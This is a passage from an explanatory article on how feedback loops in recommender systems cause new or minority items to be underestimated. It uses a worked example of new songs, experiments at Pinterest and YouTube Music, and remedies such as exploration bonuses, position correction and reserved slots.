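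### How a feedback loop creates a gap

Suppose a service adds 100 songs by new musicians. People would click on each of them 10% of the time, the same as for songs by established musicians, which the service already scores correctly. A gap can still develop:

1. The service shows each new song to 10 people.
2. By chance, about 35 of the songs get no clicks.
3. The service had started each song at 10% and given that estimate the weight of 20 showings. The score of a song with no clicks therefore falls to (20 × 0.10 + 0) / (20 + 10), or 6.7%.
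4. The service shows only songs that score above 8%, so it stops showing these 35 and gets no data that could raise their scores.

The service keeps showing songs that did well by luck, and their scores fall back to 10% as more people see them. So it corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Even if no more songs drop out, the new songs' average score settles at about 8.8%, compared with 10% for the established ones.

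*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a 2022 survey, calls this kind of situation a "learning trap". In one model it describes, firms underestimate minority workers early on, then hire only majority workers and so never discover their mistake. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2020) shows how a similar problem can arise when users pay more attention to one group and so produce more ratings for it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a loop in a simulated recommender could settle in a biased state even though neither group was underrepresented at the start.

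An audit of the songs still being shown would find nothing wrong, since their scores are about 10% and people click on them 10% of the time. Only the 35 hidden songs have the wrong scores, and recalibrating on recent clicks would not correct them because those songs have no recent clicks.

Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, also had errors among the items it showed. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest's ranking models tended to underestimate engagement with new posts and overestimate it for old ones. The models relied heavily on each post's past engagement, and new posts were scarce in the training data. Low scores then made new posts even scarcer. An audit can find errors like these. Pinterest reduced them by calibrating separately for different types of content. It also randomly withheld some past engagement figures during training,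 which made the models rely more on the content itself.

A feedback loop can also keep a model from learning about a group while every score stays calibrated. In Rastogi and Joachims's college example, the minority applicants' scores were calibrated, but the reviewers never got to these applicants, so the model could not learn which ones were qualified.

### Evidence from simulations and live services

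In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated feedback loops using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. Simulated users took a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves. The recommender retrained on their choices at regular intervals. Over time, each user's choices became less varied under every recommender tested. Demand often became more concentrated on popular items, though this depended on the recommender and the data. The simulated users also favoured popular and familiar items when they chose for themselves, so the recommenders may not be the only cause of these changes.

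In field data from *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026), earlier exposure predicted later clicks, and earlier clicks predicted later exposure. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop, but it could also arise because people have stable interests that the system has identified correctly.

Experiments that change the system provide stronger evidence. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, tested several changes on the YouTube Music homepage for two weeks each, with millions of daily visitors per test. The table gives the changes in engagement compared with the normal system, with a dash where the difference was not statistically significant:

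| Change | Releases up to 1 day old | Releases up to 7 days old | Music new to the listener | Whole homepage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost recent releases | – | – | – | −0.3% |
| Correct for position | – | −3.4% | +4.7% | – |
| Estimate uncertainty without using it | +5.3% | +1.9% | – | – |
| Boost uncertain items | +7.8% | +3.3% | – | – |
| Give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.3% | – | −1.5% | −0.4% |

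Boosting recent releases got them many more showings at first, but the effect disappeared within days. Many of the extra showings got no clicks, so other parts of the system ranked the releases lower again. A system that keeps learning can undo a simple boost in this way. The lack of clicks is also some evidence that many listeners did not want the extra releases.

### Ways to break the loop

Correcting for position is meant to keep a system from counting clicks that a song got because of its place on the page as evidence of its popularity. In the YouTube Music test, the model learned during training how much an item's position affected its chance of a click, then left that effect out when it scored items. The least-shown fifth of items got 9.2% more showings. New releases did worse, probably because those by popular artists had benefited from the old bias. The correction also changed the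 distribution of predicted click rates, so other parts of the service that relied on those predictions needed retuning.

Another correction weights each record by the inverse of the probability that the system would show the item. A record of an item with a 1% chance of appearing would count 100 times, so a few records can dominate the result. Ranganathan and colleagues found training with such weights too unstable for a live test. Weighting also can't help with items the system never shows, because they have no records to weight.

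Ranking by the upper end of an uncertainty range gives little-known items a chance to prove themselves. Gudmundsson and colleagues describe a simple version that adds a bonus to each item's value:

bonus = a / √(1 + b × number of showings)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, each of the 35 unlucky songs would get a bonus of 3.5 percentage points after 10 showings. This would raise the song's value from 6.7% to 10.2%, enough to keep it in circulation. A song with a true click rate of 2% would typically drop out after about 30 showings. Pinterest tried the bonus both inside the ranking model and as a separate term, and found the separate term easier to adjust. Keeping it separate also lets the click prediction stay calibrated.

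In tests on one part of Pinterest, the simple bonus raised engagement with little-explored posts by 3%, and a more elaborate version added another 5%. Better features for the ranking models raised it by 19%, and a dedicated pool of new posts by 17%. Across the site, the number of successful content providers nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but other changes during that time may have contributed. The benefit of the uncertainty boost at YouTube Music is also unclear. Most of the gain for new releases appeared when the team trained the model to estimate uncertainty without using the estimate to boost items, and they could not fully explain this gain. Using the estimate to boost items also reduced the diversity of artists by about 1%.

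Showing items at random gives the cleanest measurements, but it takes up places that could have gone to better recommendations. In Beutel and colleagues' randomised experiment at Google, only a small fraction of requests led to a click on either of the two shuffled items. If a group's true click rate is 1%, it takes about 38,000 random showings to estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points. A large service can easily show a group of songs that many times, but it can't do so for every song individually. The estimate also excludes items that the service removed before the random draw.

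A service can limit the loss by reserving some places for new items. In a one-month test on a platform with billions of users, *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) found that a dedicated place for new content had only a minor effect on short-term engagement and led creators to upload more. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) tested reserved places for new and little-known items, and more of the catalogue found an audience over three months. Both tests split the items as well as the users between the old and new systems. If only users were split, data gathered under the new system would also help the same items under the old one, hiding some of the benefit.

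Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues propose something similar for LinkedIn. The normal ranking would apply in 95% of sessions, and the other 5% would include members who might be qualified but about whom the model has little data. If they did well, the model would learn to recommend them in ordinary sessions too. In a hypothetical example, a list of suggested contacts goes from 75 men and 25 women to 75 men and 40 women, which raises women's share to about 35%. But this lengthens the list from 100 people to 115, and if the length were fixed, each woman added would displace someone else.

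The paper reports no test of the 5% proposal. If people responded half as often in the experimental sessions, the total response would fall by 2.5% at first, though better recommendations might make up for it later. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, a 2020 paper on hiring, suggests making such support temporary, with an algorithm that ends a subsidy for minority workers once employers are no longer at risk of underestimating them.

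### When exploration narrows the gap

Exploration can remove a gap caused by missing data. In the example of the 100 new songs, showing the 35 hidden ones to more people would bring their scores back to 10%. The measured base rates would then be equal, as the true ones always were, and the service could satisfy calibration and both balance conditions by scoring every song at 10%.

In other cases, exploration reveals a gap that was missing from the records. The service that showed only songs with a score of 10% recorded equal click rates for new and established musicians. Showing songs at random would reveal the true base rates of 1.9% and 3.7%, and therefore the conflict between calibration and balance.

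If listeners really want one group's songs less often, showing those songs more often will not close the gap. It can still reduce the conflict by improving predictions of which listeners do want them, since more accurate scores lower the total in Elzayn and Goldin's identity. Some unequal exposure may remain even with accurate predictions, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) notes.

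Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues point out that if LinkedIn's exploration settled at 70% men and 30% women, the split might reflect either a real difference or a model that could not learn from the new data. They suggest raising the women's scores slightly to check whether the model had underrated them. If the women who move up do at least as well as the people they displace, their scores were too low. If they do worse, the difference is probably real, at least for the outcome the company measures. Even then, people's current tastes may partly reflect what they have already been exposed to, and a short experiment cannot show what they would want after years of different recommendations.
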